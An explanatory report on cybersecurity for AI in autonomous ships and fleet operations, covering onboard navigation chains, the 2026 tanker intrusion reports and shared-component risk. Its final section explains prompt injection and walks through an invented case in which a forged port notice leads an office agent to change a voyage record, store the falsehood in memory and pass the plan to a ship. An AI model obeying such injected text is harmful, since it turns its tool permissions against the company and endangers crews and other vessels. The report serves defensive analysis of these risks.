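# Securing agentic and physical AI in autonomous ships and fleet operations

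## What AI do ships and fleets use, and what has to be protected?

In March 2026 Tetsuji Madarame, a former digital-transformation executive at the Japanese shipping company NYK, urged shipping companies to make protecting "AI-related assets" a top priority for the year. The remark appears in Cydome's *Maritime Cyber Trends* (2026), a threat survey by a company that sells cybersecurity for ships, and DredgeWire's *Maritime sector exposed to autonomous cyberattacks faster than ever* (2026) reported it in the trade press. Madarame pointed to how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) had spread from generative models to agents and "now even physical AI", and into navigation, fleet planning and maintenance. This is one practitioner's opinion, and Madarame did not list the assets. A useful list covers everything an AI system depends on: models, training and operating data, instructions, credentials,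 tools, sensors, links and control software.

Shipping companies adopt these systems largely because they are short of seafarers. *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, cites a 2021 industry estimate that the world would lack around 89,000 ships' officers by 2026. The Nippon Foundation's *Autonomous Seas* (2026) reports that most crew members in Japan's domestic shipping are in their fifties. The foundation, which funds Japan's autonomous ship programme, also makes a safety argument, attributing roughly 80% of maritime accidents to human error. That figure does not account for accidents that people on the bridge prevented, so it cannot show on its own that software would do better.

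### From text to tools to steering gear

Generative AI produces text, images or other content for a person to use. The Japanese shipping company Mitsui O.S.K. Lines (MOL) has used it ashore since 1 July 2026. MarineLink's *MOL, IBM Japan Launch AI Platform for Vessel Operations* (2026) describes an assistant that searches past voyage records and current information for risks to MOL's ships and presents them to staff at a safety centre. The staff decide what to do, so a mistake in the output can affect a ship only if they fail to notice it.

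An AI agent is a system in which a model chooses actions towards a goal and carries them out through software tools. A tool is a function that other software offers to the model, such as searching a mailbox, changing a record or sending a message. The model receives a goal and a description of the tools, then produces a request to use one of them. Ordinary software executes the request and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next step. The permissions on the account behind each tool limit what the agent can do, however good or bad the model is.

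MarineLink's *Veson Nautical Launches AI-Powered Platform for Maritime Trade* (2026) describes CoCaptain as an assistant that lets companies that hire out and operate ships question voyage data in ordinary language. It launched alongside a mail program that sorts messages automatically. Veson has since added eleven agentic workflows for chartering, operations and claims, according to The Shipping Tribune's *Veson Nautical Launches CoCaptain Agentic Workflows*. Users can now also tell the software to change a voyage record, and Veson promises on its *CoCaptain* page that they see each change before it takes effect. Veson chose to include this review step, and an agent could work without it.

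Physical AI is AI whose outputs move a machine such as a ship, vehicle or robot. It acts through actuators, the devices that turn a signal into motion. On a ship, these are mainly the steering gear that swings the rudder and the controls that set engine power. A system that recognises a fishing boat in a camera image and alters course around it is physical AI, even if it contains no language model. Agentic and physical AI can also work in sequence, as when an AI agent in an office proposes a route and navigation software on board follows it.

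A fictional shipping line makes such connections easier to trace. It runs 20 container feeder ships, the smaller vessels that carry containers between regional ports and large hubs. Each sails with a reduced crew and has automated collision avoidance. Staff supervise all 20 from one remote operations centre, a site ashore for supervising or controlling ships. In the fleet office, a language-model agent reads weather forecasts, email and charter instructions (orders from the customer who has hired a ship) and proposes routes and speeds. Most of these parts have real counterparts in service or in early use, but the combination and its size are invented.

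### How data becomes movement

On one of the feeder ships, the chain begins with sensors. A global navigation satellite system (GNSS) receiver calculates the ship's position from the signals of GPS, Galileo or similar systems. Radar measures the distance and bearing of objects, and cameras supply images. The Automatic Identification System (AIS) receives other ships' broadcasts of their identity, position and movement. Object-detection software finds vessels and buoys in the images and radar returns, matches them with the AIS messages, and keeps a list of nearby objects with their courses and speeds.

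Collision-avoidance software then calculates how close each object will come if nobody changes course. Let **r** be the other ship's position relative to one's own and **v** its relative velocity. The two ships are closest after the time t = −(**r**·**v**)/|**v**|², when the distance between them is |**r** + **v**t|. Suppose another ship is 6 nautical miles ahead and 0.2 miles to one side, and the two approach each other on opposite courses at 12 knots each. They close at 24 knots and pass 0.2 miles (about 370 metres) apart after 15 minutes. If the data wrongly places the other ship one mile farther to the side, the formula gives a passing distance of 1.2 miles, and the software may not turn the ship.

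When the predicted distance falls below a set limit, the software looks for a new course that complies with the international collision regulations. The autopilot converts that course into rudder angles by repeatedly comparing the actual heading with the desired one and correcting the difference. The steering gear and engine carry out the commands, and their sensors send back the rudder angle and engine speed.

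A satellite link carries positions, alarms and engine data ashore and brings routes and commands back. Staff in the remote operations centre cannot watch every reading from 20 ships. SINTEF says its project with the equipment maker Kongsberg Maritime has developed a system that shows only the most critical information in normal operation. When a ship runs into difficulty, the system alerts the crew ashore and switches to a full view of that ship. If several ships have problems at once, a second shore crew takes over some of them. If a fleet planner accepts a route that the office agent proposes in the morning, the autopilot can be steering by it that night.

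iTrust, SUTD (2023), a cybersecurity centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, grouped these parts into four systems in its guidelines for ships without crew. They are the shore control centre, the communication system, a ship controller for functions such as engines, mooring and cargo, and a navigation system for awareness, routes, collision avoidance and weather. According to the guidelines, the main weakness is these systems' exposure to the outside world rather than their links with one another. But once an attacker is in, the links let the damage spread.

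Two older terms divide the same equipment differently. Information technology (IT) means the computers and networks that handle business data, email and planning. Operational technology (OT) means those that monitor or control physical equipment such as engines and steering. On the fictional line, the agent and its mailbox are IT, while the autopilot and engine controls are OT. According to iTrust, SUTD, an attack on IT does not usually threaten life or the safe operation of the ship, while an attack on OT does. Jeroen Pijpker, a researcher at NHL Stenden University in the Netherlands, similarly asks owners in the Cydome report to treat OT on board as safety-critical, with strong separation between networks.

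The fictional agent weakens that separation without any attack, because its routes begin in IT and end in OT. Real networks often mix the two as well. MarineLink reported on a security review of digital operations on ships and at remote industrial sites on land. Of the sites assessed in 2025, 60% relied on shared infrastructure. Between 30% and 40% of OT assets were at first unknown or unmanaged. The figures combine ships with land sites, but they suggest that a company may have to find its AI-related assets before it can protect them.

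### Degrees of autonomy

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, defines a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) as one that can, to a varying degree, operate independently of human interaction. That covers a great deal, so the IMO distinguishes four degrees, which iTrust, SUTD reproduced in full:

- **Degree one:** seafarers on board operate the ship with automated processes and decision support. Some operations may run unsupervised at times, with the crew ready to take control.
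- **Degree two:** people control the ship from another location, and seafarers on board can take over.
- **Degree three:** people control the ship from another location, and nobody is on board.
- **Degree four:** the ship's own operating system makes decisions and determines actions.

Companies often use another scale, the one for self-driving cars, in which "Level 4" means that a vehicle drives without human intervention in a designated area and under certain conditions. The Nippon Foundation's *World's 1st Automated Coastal Container Vessel (MASS) Enters Commercial Service* (2026) applies this label to a ship and notes that it borrowed the car definition for convenience because the IMO was still discussing its own.

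The car levels describe how much of the task the software can perform, whereas the IMO degrees also consider where the people are. A ship can therefore have Level 4 functions and still be close to degree one because a full bridge crew is ready to intervene. The fictional feeder ships are also close to degree one, with added supervision from shore. When reading an announcement, the number of people on board is worth checking before the level. The IMO has adopted a voluntary safety code for these ships, in effect since 1 July 2026 according to its *Autonomous Shipping (MASS)* page.

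### What is in service in late 2026

Most ships that use AI for navigation carry a crew. The most widely installed product appears to be HiNAS Control from Avikus, a subsidiary of the Korean shipbuilding group HD Hyundai. MarineLink's *Landmark Contract Inked on Autonomous Nav* (2026) classes it as a "Level 2" system that actively controls the vessel. In cars, Level 2 means that a human supervises throughout. In January, Avikus (2026) announced a contract for 40 ships of the Korean carrier HMM, which took its total for large commercial vessels past 100 units. That total includes the new order, so it does not show how many ships already sail with the system. In July, Avikus (2026) announced another order that will bring the Korean line KMTC to fourteen equipped ships. A review by ABS (2025), an American classification society that inspects and certifies ships, is better evidence of actual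 use. It examined a method for estimating fuel savings based on performance data from ships with HiNAS Control installed.

Japan has gone further with fewer ships. In an August update The Nippon Foundation (2026) listed four vessels on regular commercial routes with Level 4-equivalent navigation:

- *Olympia Dream Seto*, a 65-metre ferry in the Seto Inland Sea that can carry 500 passengers
- *Genbu*, a 134.9-metre container ship between Kobe and Tokyo, and the only one of the four that its builders designed for autonomy from the start
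- *Hokuren Maru No. 2*, a 173.8-metre cargo ship for wheeled loads, on a round trip of some 1,600 kilometres through waters known for fog and fishing boats
- *Mikage*, a 749-gross-ton container ship between Kobe and Nagoya.

*Genbu* comes closest to the fictional feeder ships. It can carry 700 standard containers and entered service on 30 January 2026. According to the Nippon Foundation, the ship has cameras and radar to monitor its surroundings, automated docking, and remote engine monitoring. The foundation's photographs show a crew member at the screens on the bridge. Two shore centres support the four ships, and one of the centres is in a trailer that staff can move away from a disaster.

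The Nippon Foundation calls these operations "fully autonomous", which can mislead. Its *World's First Fully Autonomous Passenger Ferry to Start Commercial Service in Japan* says that experienced crew stay aboard the ferry and can override the system by hand. When the ferry entered service in December 2025, JST, Japan's science and technology agency, reported that the operator would make full use of the autonomous functions only once the crew knew the system better. The foundation's August update does not give the share of each voyage that the software now steers. The foundation aims for half of the coastal fleet to be crewless by 2040.

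Norway is moving jobs from ship to shore one at a time. The electric cargo vessel *Marit* was designed to cross the Oslofjord without a crew, but SINTEF reports that it still carries two people while it awaits final approval. Three ships now sail without a chief engineer on board, because one engineer in a remote operations centre looks after all of them. Kongsberg Maritime named the ships in the trial as *Marit*, its sister *Therese* and the container ship *Yara Birkeland*. The partners next want approval to bring the navigator ashore, and then the captain.

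Crewless vessels are already in use, but they are small and do different work from cargo ships. *Reach Remote 1*, a 24-metre craft that maps and inspects the seabed, is controlled from shore with nobody aboard. Laursen (2026), in *Autonomous Vehicles Solve (and Create) Problems for Ports*, described a crewless Triton craft at the port of Gulfport in Mississippi and an order of at least 20 Saildrone Voyagers for the United States Navy. Operators can learn something about remote control and communications from these craft, but much less about running a loaded container ship in a busy strait. Morgan (2026), in *IMO Adopts MASS Code*, expects conventional crewed ships to dominate commercial shipping for the foreseeable future.

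Agents in fleet offices are newer, and most public information about them comes from their vendors. The closest match to the fictional agent is Propel, from the software company ZeroNorth. According to MarineLink's *ZeroNorth Launches Agentic AI Solution for Maritime Operations* (2026), it writes a voyage plan, communicates with the master (the ship's captain), incorporates the master's feedback and updates the plan. The operator stays "in the loop", but the announcement doesn't specify whether a person must approve each message. ZeroNorth's own service team had used the agent for three months by August, when the company gave early access to Cargill, Ultrabulk and CMB.TECH. It planned a wider release later that year.

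Admiral, an agent from Helm Operations for ships' records and administration, is at an earlier stage than Veson's workflows, which are already on sale to existing clients. MarineLink's *Helm Brings Agentic AI to Maritime Operations with Admiral* (2026) gives 1 December 2026 as the start of testing with selected customers and early 2027 for general release. The agent works within the customer's existing permissions, and customers can connect its data to outside assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

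Other projects are still plans or trials. NYK (2025) ordered a car carrier with an autonomous navigation system, for delivery in March 2026, and intended to test the technology on commercial voyages. In June ABS (2026) and three Korean companies agreed to do a concept study of a bridge that the crew of a very large ore carrier could leave unattended, but only in low-risk conditions such as open-ocean passage.

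### The assets and how they fail

Security specialists ask what happens if someone steals an asset (loss of confidentiality), alters it (loss of integrity) or makes it unavailable (loss of availability). The table applies these three cases to the fictional line.

| Asset | If stolen | If altered | If unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models for object detection and route proposals | An attacker can study at leisure which objects or situations the model gets wrong | The detector misses certain vessels, or the agent prefers unsuitable routes | Crew keep lookout by eye and radar; planners make routes by hand |
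| Training and operating data | Competitors learn about customers, speeds and fuel use | New models learn the errors; a false forecast sends a ship into bad weather | Planners work with old information |
| Instructions, including safety limits and charter orders | Outsiders learn the limits within which the agent works | The agent pursues the wrong goal or ignores a required distance from shallow water | The agent stops, or works without its limits |
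| Credentials such as passwords and access keys | An outsider can act as a member of staff or as the agent | An attacker gives an account more permissions | Staff cannot log in when a ship needs help |
| Tools for mail, records and sending routes | The design reveals what the agent is able to do | The tool sends a different route from the one the planner approved | Staff contact the ship by radio or telephone |
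| Sensors | Recordings reveal the ship's movements and equipment | The software steers correctly for a false picture of the surroundings | Crew navigate with the remaining instruments |
| Links between ship and shore | Outsiders read positions, alarms and commands | The ship receives a command that the centre never sent | The centre loses sight of the ship, and the crew are on their own |
| Control software for autopilot and engine | An attacker can search a copy for flaws | Rudder or engine no longer follows the command | Crew steer by hand, slow down or stop |

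For the fleet office, theft may well cost the most, since charter terms and customer data have commercial value. For a ship under way, outages and alterations matter more. An outage is usually obvious and a trained crew can respond to it, but an alteration can go unnoticed while every screen looks normal, as with the ship whose position was wrong by a mile. Most of the manual remedies in the last column need somebody on board. Without a crew, the ship depends on whatever its designers built in for that case.

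The assets in the table are also connected. Someone with a shift supervisor's password could change instructions and send routes without tampering with a model or a sensor, so credentials matter more than their place in the table suggests. The fictional shipping line would probably buy the language model, the collision-avoidance software and the satellite service from different companies, so its inventory needs to record who maintains each asset and who has the right to change it.

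## Why does a compromised agent or ship matter more than a compromised chatbot?

Suppose an attacker alters one entry in the fictional line's chart data, so that a sandbank under 6 metres of water appears to be under 20. The damage depends on which system uses the entry. A planner who asks a chatbot whether a ship can pass there gets a wrong answer, but may still ask the master, who knows the strait. The office agent may write a shorter route across the bank and send it to every ship due to pass that week. If a ship's route software relies on the same entry, it raises no alarm, and the autopilot follows the track until the ship runs aground.

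| | Chatbot | Fleet agent | Steering system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a person review the output before it takes effect? | Yes; nothing happens until someone acts on the answer | Only if the company has built in an approval step | Not command by command; crew or shore staff watch and can intervene |
| How fast can harm follow? | As fast as the reader acts, often hours or days | Seconds for a message, hours for a route | Minutes in traffic or near land, hours in open ocean |
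| Can people undo it? | Usually, by ignoring or correcting the answer | Changed records, yes; disclosed data and payments, often not | A wrong course, yes, while there is room to turn; a collision or grounding, no |
| Who is exposed? | The user and people who rely on the user | Customers, suppliers and every ship the agent plans for | Crew, other vessels, ports and coasts |

Fleet agents differ a lot in how much review they get. Veson promises a review step, while ZeroNorth has not specified one for every message. Reviewers can also rush their approval. A planner who spends two minutes on each of 20 proposed routes has probably not checked every leg against a second chart. DredgeWire reported that Katerina Raptaki, IT manager at the Greek shipping company Navios, expects people to ask "why was it trusted?" after an incident, rather than whether the AI was wrong.

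How long a crew has to correct a wrong turn depends on where the ship is. At 12 knots a feeder ship covers about 370 metres a minute, so in a busy strait the bridge crew may have only a few minutes to notice the turn and correct it. In mid-ocean the same turn might only waste fuel for hours. An email from the office agent reaches its recipient within seconds wherever the ship is, and nobody can take back the charter terms it contains.

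Money is hard to recover too. DredgeWire relayed two cases from Cydome's report. In one, a European energy company lost $25 million after attackers cloned its finance chief's voice to order an urgent transfer. In the other, criminals altered the account details in an email and diverted $200,000 meant for the family of a dead seafarer. People, not AI agents, made both payments, but an agent with access to a payment tool could make the same mistake many times before anyone checked the accounts.

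A compromised chatbot's false answer does harm only if someone believes it and acts on it. A fleet agent can remove that step, and a steering system largely does. The harm from a chatbot can still be as bad as that from a steering fault if, for example, an engineer follows a false answer about handling dangerous cargo, and an attacker who alters a popular chatbot reaches all of its users. But a planner who uses a chatbot has chosen to do so, while a compromised ship also endangers people who had no say in how it is steered, such as the crew of a fishing boat in its path.

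### VL Prosperity, August to October 2026

Attackers have already broken into the networks of ships in service, although the best-known recent case involved a conventional crewed tanker, the 333-metre, Liberian-flagged *VL Prosperity*. It loaded nearly 2 million barrels of Saudi oil in Egypt in late July and left for Texas, according to *US Coast Guard and FBI Conduct Cyberattack Probes on Tankers* (2026), a Bloomberg story published by gCaptain. *The VL Prosperity Breach* (Martin, 2026), an opinion article, puts the cargo at roughly 2.3 million barrels.

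Iran's semi-official news agency Mehr published the story first, on 20 August. MarineLink's *U.S. Bound Tankers Hacked, says USCG* (2026), a Reuters report, summarises its claims. Mehr described "a major cyberattack" in the Strait of Gibraltar that had knocked out the ship's communications for 30 hours. Citing an unnamed crew member, it said hackers had entered the engine-room systems, reduced the flow of cooling water, increased the engine speed and disabled the fuel and engine-oil tank. *Coast Guard, FBI boarded tanker after attack by ‘foreign cyber actors’* (Greig, 2026) notes that Mehr dated the attack to 7 August. A crew member could know these details first-hand, but Iran was in conflict with the United States at the time, and its media had an interest in making an attack on a US-bound tanker look severe.

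The US Coast Guard and the FBI boarded the ship on 21 August. Greig says the team consisted of law-enforcement officers, a vessel inspector and cyber specialists from both agencies. CBS News' *Coast Guard, FBI boarded Texas-bound commercial oil tanker to investigate cyberattack* (2026) reported that it examined the ship's IT and OT and worked with the crew and operators to remove the intruders. Martin says the team stayed for four days.

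The agencies said nothing publicly until mid-September, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported on the investigation. The Coast Guard then confirmed that "foreign cyber actors" had apparently compromised a ship's network. It said there were currently "no reports of operational disruptions", unstable vessels, danger to crews or harm to the environment. HMM Ocean Service, the South Korean company that manages the tanker's safety and technical matters, said in a reply published by gCaptain on 16 September that the Coast Guard had cleared the ship for normal operations. The company was waiting for the final US investigation report.

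The official statement describes the situation in mid-September, and an absence of reports is weaker evidence than a finding that nothing happened. The statement is also hard to reconcile with 30 hours of lost communications, unless officials regarded the outage as over or did not count it as a disruption. Besides Mehr, ABC News' *Coast Guard, FBI investigating after 2 oil tankers bound for US* (2026) also reports the outage, citing US sources who said that hackers struck the ship in the Strait of Gibraltar and that it lost communications for over 30 hours.

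On 5 October, Bloomberg published a further story, which Claims Journal carried as *Hackers Breached Propulsion System of US-Bound Oil Tanker* (2026). In it, unnamed US officials said investigators had found evidence that hackers temporarily gained access to the ship's propulsion system. It was unclear how long the access lasted or what the hackers could have controlled with it. The FBI repeated the earlier statement, and the Coast Guard declined to comment.

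Four days later Martin wrote that claims of direct access to propulsion, navigation and cargo systems came only from Iranian state media. The Bloomberg story contradicts this for propulsion, but no US official appears to have confirmed the claims about navigation and cargo systems on *VL Prosperity*.

The accounts also disagree about places:

- **Where the intrusion happened.** Mehr and ABC News' sources place it at Gibraltar. The Coast Guard, as CBS News reported, placed it during the Atlantic crossing. Bloomberg's officials described access to the propulsion system as the ship approached Texas.
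- **Where the boarding happened.** The Coast Guard, the FBI and Reuters place it in the Gulf of Mexico. Martin places it in the Atlantic.

One intrusion could explain all three locations in the first group if attackers entered near Gibraltar and kept their access for about two weeks. No official has said this happened. The agencies' account of the boarding deserves more weight than an opinion article.

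How serious the breach was depends on how far the attackers got. The evidence that outsiders entered the ship's network is good, since the Coast Guard and FBI both reported signs of it. The evidence that they reached the propulsion system comes from officials who spoke anonymously. Mehr's unnamed crew member is the only source for the claim that cooling and engine speed were changed. *The Tanker Cyberattacks and the Exposed Merchant Fleet*, an unsigned online summary, reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA said the intruders had apparently not gained control of either ship. That would fit with the attackers having access but never using it, or using it only briefly.

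It is also not known who did it. ABC News' sources said investigators were considering Iran or another actor seeking to exploit the conflict. No group had claimed responsibility when Greig reported on the case in mid-September.

### The other tankers

The same agencies boarded a second tanker on 24 August. The *Wall Street Journal* called it a liquefied natural gas (LNG) carrier, according to gCaptain. Martin identifies it as *Kohaku*, a 227-metre liquefied petroleum gas tanker, and writes that both ships had passed through Gibraltar on their way to Texas. The Coast Guard mentioned only the first boarding, while the FBI reported signs of compromise on both ships' networks. MarineLink noted that neither agency explained the difference.

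In a third, weaker case, the crew of *Vivit Africa LNG* suddenly could not use some of the ship's internal control systems in early September, on the way from Louisiana to Italy, and reported a suspected cyberattack. Claims Journal's *Another Tanker Suffers Failure as Crew Suspect Cyber Attack* (2026) attributes this account to people familiar with the matter. The Italian Coast Guard described a malfunction in the cargo monitoring systems and could not identify its cause. Kongsberg Maritime, which supplied some of the ship's equipment, considered it too early to draw conclusions.

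The crew reportedly made much graver claims to the trade publication Splash247. They wrote that attackers had briefly controlled steam pressure and safety valves, and that faults in the tank-pressure controls had raised the risk of an explosion. Splash247 did not verify these claims, according to the unsigned summary. Whatever the cause, the ship left Italian waters without delivering its cargo. A suspected attack can therefore prevent a delivery even if investigators never confirm it.

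By September, US agencies were tracking cyber threats against nearly 20 ships worldwide, but nobody has published how many of those ships attackers actually entered. *Avis de gros temps sur le transport maritime d’hydrocarbures* (2026), from the French trade publication LeMagIT, described a series of OT compromises on oil and gas tankers with operational effects. This goes further than anything the US agencies have said publicly.

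In February 2019, a large ship bound for New York and New Jersey arrived with malware that had badly degraded its onboard computers but left its essential controls unaffected, according to CyberScoop's *After ‘significant’ malware attack, U.S. Coast Guard issues maritime security advisory*. HSToday quoted Coast Guard Vice Admiral Daniel Abel on a "cyber boarding" of a ship at anchor, possibly the same one. The team confirmed that the ship's control systems were not at risk before allowing it into port. If Bloomberg's officials are right, the attackers on *VL Prosperity* went further than the 2019 malware and reached the ship's controls.

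### From a crewed tanker to an autonomous ship

No source found so far links the *VL Prosperity* breach to AI on board, either as the target or as the way in. HMM Ocean Service shares its name with HMM, the carrier that ordered Avikus's navigation system, but none of the accounts places that system on this tanker. We therefore cannot conclude from this case whether collision-avoidance software or an AI agent is easier to attack than other ship software.

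The engine controls on the fictional feeder ships carry out commands from the autopilot and the shore centre. An attacker who reaches those controls directly doesn't need to deceive an AI model and can bypass every check its developers added. If outsiders could get into the propulsion system of a conventional tanker, a shipping line can't assume that the same system is safe on a ship with more connections to shore.

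Losing communications matters even more for remote operation. *VL Prosperity* had a captain and engineers on board who could keep the ship running without a link. A feeder ship at 12 knots covers 360 nautical miles in 30 hours. With nobody aboard, it would have to cover that distance, or stop and wait, without human supervision. Staff at the remote operations centre would not know whether the silence came from a broken antenna or from an attacker who also had access to the engine controls.

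The crew also took part in the response, and the agencies' joint statement called them "critical partners" in dealing with the threat, according to ABC News. Svante Einarsson, head of cyber security at the ship advisory firm DNV, told Bloomberg that most vessels can fall back on other systems and keep operating, though how well people manage this is a separate question. On a crewless ship, investigators would have to bring their own engineers or rely on records from computers that the attackers may have altered.

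A crewless *VL Prosperity* would not necessarily have had an accident. The attackers may not have known how to cause one, or may not have wanted to, and designers of a crewless ship may build in stronger barriers than an ordinary tanker has. We can't measure either possibility from this case.

### One ship or twenty

The harm described so far involves one ship at a time. A fleet can also suffer a common-mode failure, in which one fault or compromise affects many ships at once because they share a component. On the fictional shipping line, that component could be the office agent, the remote operations centre or the collision-avoidance software that all 20 ships use.

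A simple calculation shows how much this changes. First assume that each ship has a 1% chance of compromise in a year and that the ships' risks are independent, so that an attack on one makes an attack on another neither more nor less likely. The number of compromised ships, X, then follows a binomial distribution. The chance that exactly k of the 20 are compromised is

P(X = k) = C(20, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁰⁻ᵏ

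where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k ships from 20. For k = 5 there are 15,504 ways, and the formula gives about 1.33 in a million. Adding the much smaller chances for six to 20 ships brings the total to about 1.4 in a million.

Assume instead that the only risk is one shared component with a 1% chance per year of compromising all 20 ships. The chance of five or more compromised ships in a year is then 1 in 100, about 7,300 times higher than with independent risks. Yet the expected number of compromised ships per year is 0.2 in both cases (20 × 0.01 with independent risks, 0.01 × 20 with the shared component).

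| | Independent risks | One shared component |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of compromised ships per year | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| At least one ship in a year | 18% | 1% |
| Five or more ships in a year | 1.4 in a million | 1 in 100 |
| All 20 ships in a year | 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1 in 100 |
| No compromise at all in ten years | 13% | 90% |

The last row shows that past incidents can be a misleading measure of security. A shipping line whose ships share a vulnerable component has a 90% chance of going ten years without a compromised ship. A line with independent risks will probably have dealt with one or two in that time, so its managers may look worse at their jobs, even though they will have had practice handling a compromise.

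For a remote operations centre, the number of ships in trouble at the same time matters more than the yearly average. With the second shore crew in SINTEF's design, a centre might cope with two or three such ships, but probably not with 20, some of them in narrow waters.

A real fleet would not exactly meet the assumptions behind these results. The 1% is illustrative, and official records are little help in finding a better figure. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the Coast Guard could not readily retrieve complete results from its own cybersecurity inspections. The calculation counts each ship at most once a year and treats all compromises as equally serious. It also leaves out the company's response. After the first alarm, the company could disconnect the remaining ships if it noticed in time and they could sail safely without the shared component.

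An attacker who reaches a ship may also fail to interfere with it. If an attacker who has reached all 20 ships through the component has only a one-in-four chance of interfering with each, independently of the others, the chance of interference with five or more ships in a year is still about 0.6%, or 1 in 170.

Real fleets face both independent and shared risks. If each ship keeps its own 1% risk and a shared component adds only a 0.1% chance of exposing them all, the chance that five or more ships are exposed rises to about 1 in 1,000, some 730 times the figure for independent risks alone. A small weakness in a component every ship uses can therefore outweigh larger weaknesses on individual ships. Attackers have already cut the satellite links of 116 tankers through a single provider.

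The 2026 tanker cases could fit either pattern. Suspected intrusions on several ships within a few weeks seem unlikely to be a coincidence, but one attacker may have tried many ships separately. None of the accounts identifies a component that *VL Prosperity*, *Kohaku* and *Vivit Africa LNG* had in common. If investigators find one, its other users will need to know quickly.

### Are AI tools making attackers faster?

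Cydome, which has a commercial interest in the answer, argues that they are. According to DredgeWire, Cydome's report draws on operational data, incident logs and the views of 13 industry leaders. DredgeWire's account doesn't give a sample or method for the individual figures, so each needs to be assessed separately.

DredgeWire reports that the time between the publication of a software flaw and its use by attackers fell from 63 days in 2018 to five days by 2024 and less than 48 hours today, and it credits AI-powered hacking tools with the latest drop. The figures aren't tied to a specific industry, so they may describe software in general rather than ships. Most of the fall also came before the period DredgeWire attributes to AI, with a drop of 58 days between 2018 and 2024 and about three since.

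A related figure does refer to ships, ports and offshore sites, where attackers "weaponise" up to 60% of newly disclosed flaws within 48 hours. Weaponising a flaw normally means producing a working method of attack, which doesn't mean that anyone has used it to break into a ship. The 60% is also an upper limit, so the true share could be much lower.

Cydome also says that AI now generates 83% of the phishing emails aimed at multinational crews, often in the recipient's own language. These emails try to trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files. The figure is uncertain because AI-written emails are hard to identify reliably when the text is well written. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't measure how often the emails succeed. A shipping line would learn more by comparing the share of crew members who opened the links before and after attackers began using AI.

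The claimed 1,600% rise in voice phishing (phishing by telephone) has no starting number, so it could mean an increase from one call to 17 or from 1,000 to 17,000.

Individual cases are better evidence that attackers use AI at all. Besides the cloned voice of the finance chief, Cydome describes an infiltrator who used a stolen identity and an AI-manipulated photograph, passed four video interviews, got a job at a company, and then tried to reach internal servers. AI helped deceive people ashore in both cases, but neither involved control of a ship. Both cases come from a vendor's collection, so they cannot show how common such attacks are.

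The U.S. Coast Guard's annual report, based on its specialists' work with ports and shipping companies, gives a different view of the sector. One of its key points for 2025 is that a terminal operating system, the software that runs a container terminal, is only as secure as its configuration. SecureWorld's *U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Report* also mentions attackers who bypass badly configured multi-factor authentication, the extra check after a password. Attackers can exploit both problems without AI. This doesn't refute Cydome, since AI tools could help them find badly configured systems sooner, but it puts more weight on mistakes that companies can correct themselves.

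The tanker cases don't settle the question. No account of them mentions the attackers using AI, and Corey Ranslem, who runs the maritime security group Dryad Global, told Reuters that attacking a ship is not that difficult.

For a ship at sea, the dispute over two days or five may matter less than it seems. *VL Prosperity* was about three weeks out of Egypt when the agencies boarded it. If a ship receives software updates only in port, a flaw made public on the day of departure stays unpatched for the whole crossing. On a voyage that long, even the slower attackers of 2024 would have had more than two weeks to exploit it.

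## How can an attacker misuse the tools of an AI agent in the fleet office?

An attacker may be able to influence the fictional line's office agent by email, without a software flaw or a stolen password. The agent reads incoming email as part of its work, so anyone who knows the address can put text in front of the model. If the model treats that text as an instruction, the attacker can use any tools the company has connected to it.

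### Why a model can't reliably separate instructions from data

A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. In the fleet office, that sequence might contain the developer's rules, a planner's request for a route and three emails that the mail tool found. The model calculates a likely next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats this until its answer or tool request is complete. Labels can mark where the planner's request ends and an email begins, but the labels are tokens too. Training can make the model more likely to follow the planner than the email, but nothing in the calculation guarantees that it will.

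In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts prompt injection with an older weakness in databases. Attackers used to type database commands into web forms, and badly written websites executed them. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's entry to the database separately, so that the database never executes the entry. Language models have no equivalent separation, so David C thinks developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection and should try to reduce the likelihood and damage of attacks.

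Prompt injection means placing text or images in a model's input that the model treats as instructions. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the system as a user. In an indirect one, the attacker hides it in material that the system will read later, such as an email, a web page or a file. Indirect injection is the greater risk for a shipping line, because outsiders can send it email but can't normally give its agent orders. Models that navigate with cameras can also encounter written words in their surroundings.

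A successful prompt injection changes a chatbot's answer, but in an agent it can change the next tool call. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 78 papers on these attacks and the defences against them in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*. They note that tool results enter the same memory as the developer's rules. Of the 37 attack papers they reviewed, 30 covered attacks meant to alter what the system did, and only four covered attacks meant to steal data.

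An agent that obeys an injected instruction becomes a confused deputy, a trusted program that an attacker tricks into using its permissions for them. For example, an attacker with no right to change a voyage record could email instructions that lead the agent to change it. When planning for the worst case, David C recommends assuming that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call.

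A shipping line's agent must act on some of the information in its emails, so telling it to ignore everything in them would not work. If a port closes a channel, for example, the agent should change the route, even though the news comes from outside. Wang and colleagues call such tasks context-dependent and found that existing benchmarks largely leave them out. A defence that blocks outside text can therefore score well on those benchmarks and still make the agent useless to a fleet planner.

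### A false port notice

The following case is invented, because no public account found so far describes an attack like this on a shipping company's agent. One of the feeder ships is due at a port in two days.

1. The attacker sends the fleet office an email that looks like a notice from the port authority. According to the notice, the usual approach is closed and ships must wait in a different area. The email also contains text aimed at the agent, which a busy planner would probably overlook.
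2. The agent searches the mailbox for news about the port. The mail tool returns the notice, and its text joins the planner's request in the model's input.
3. The model changes its plan. It now aims to send the ship to the false waiting area, and it saves the closure in its long-term memory for later voyages.
4. The agent asks a tool to change the voyage record. The software behind the tool checks whether the agent's account may change records, finds that it may, and makes the change. It doesn't check where the idea came from.
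5. A second agent, which sends finished plans to the ships, finds a new plan from the planning agent's account and forwards it.
6. The plan reaches the ship over the usual link and under the company's name. The route software finds enough water along the track. The officer on watch has received dozens of correct plans in the same way and accepts this one.

The ship then waits in the wrong place, burns extra fuel and perhaps loses its berth. In a crowded approach it could also get in the way of other traffic. A depth check would stop a route across a charted sandbank, but it can't reveal that the port never issued the notice.

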